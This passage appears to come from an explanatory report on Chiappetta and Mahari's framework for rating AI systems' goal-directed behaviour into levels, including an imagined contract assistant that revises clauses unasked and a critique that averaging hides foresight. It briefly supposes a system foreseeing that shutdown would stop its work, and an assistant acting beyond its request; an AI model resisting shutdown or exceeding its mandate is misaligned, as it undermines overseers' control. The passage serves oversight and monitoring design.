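They use "intentionality" to mean a behavioural profile, without implying consciousness. The profile combines steering, forecasting and persistence, which makes it broader than any of the research measures. They recommend that developers keep systems at a level suited to the setting, such as 1 or 2, by limiting memory, planning depth or tool use.

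Chiappetta and Mahari's example is an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts, revises clauses without being asked and anticipates legal risks. They give it an average score of about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve its key clauses. If an evaluator took one point off any of the five scores, the average would fall to 2.8 and the assistant would drop to level 2. They call the thresholds provisional and say that nobody has yet validated the test or shown that different evaluators would agree.

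Averaging also hides foresight, the property that matters most in the argument about power. Suppose a system scores 4 on purpose, commitment and coherence but 0 on foresight and volition, as a very persistent rule-follower might, for an average of 2.4. A system that scores 4 on foresight and 2 on everything else has the same average and is assigned the same level, but only the second system could foresee that being switched off would stop its work. Chiappetta and Mahari also recommend looking at the separate scores, and they suggest closer monitoring and safeguards against manipulation where foresight and coherence are both strong.
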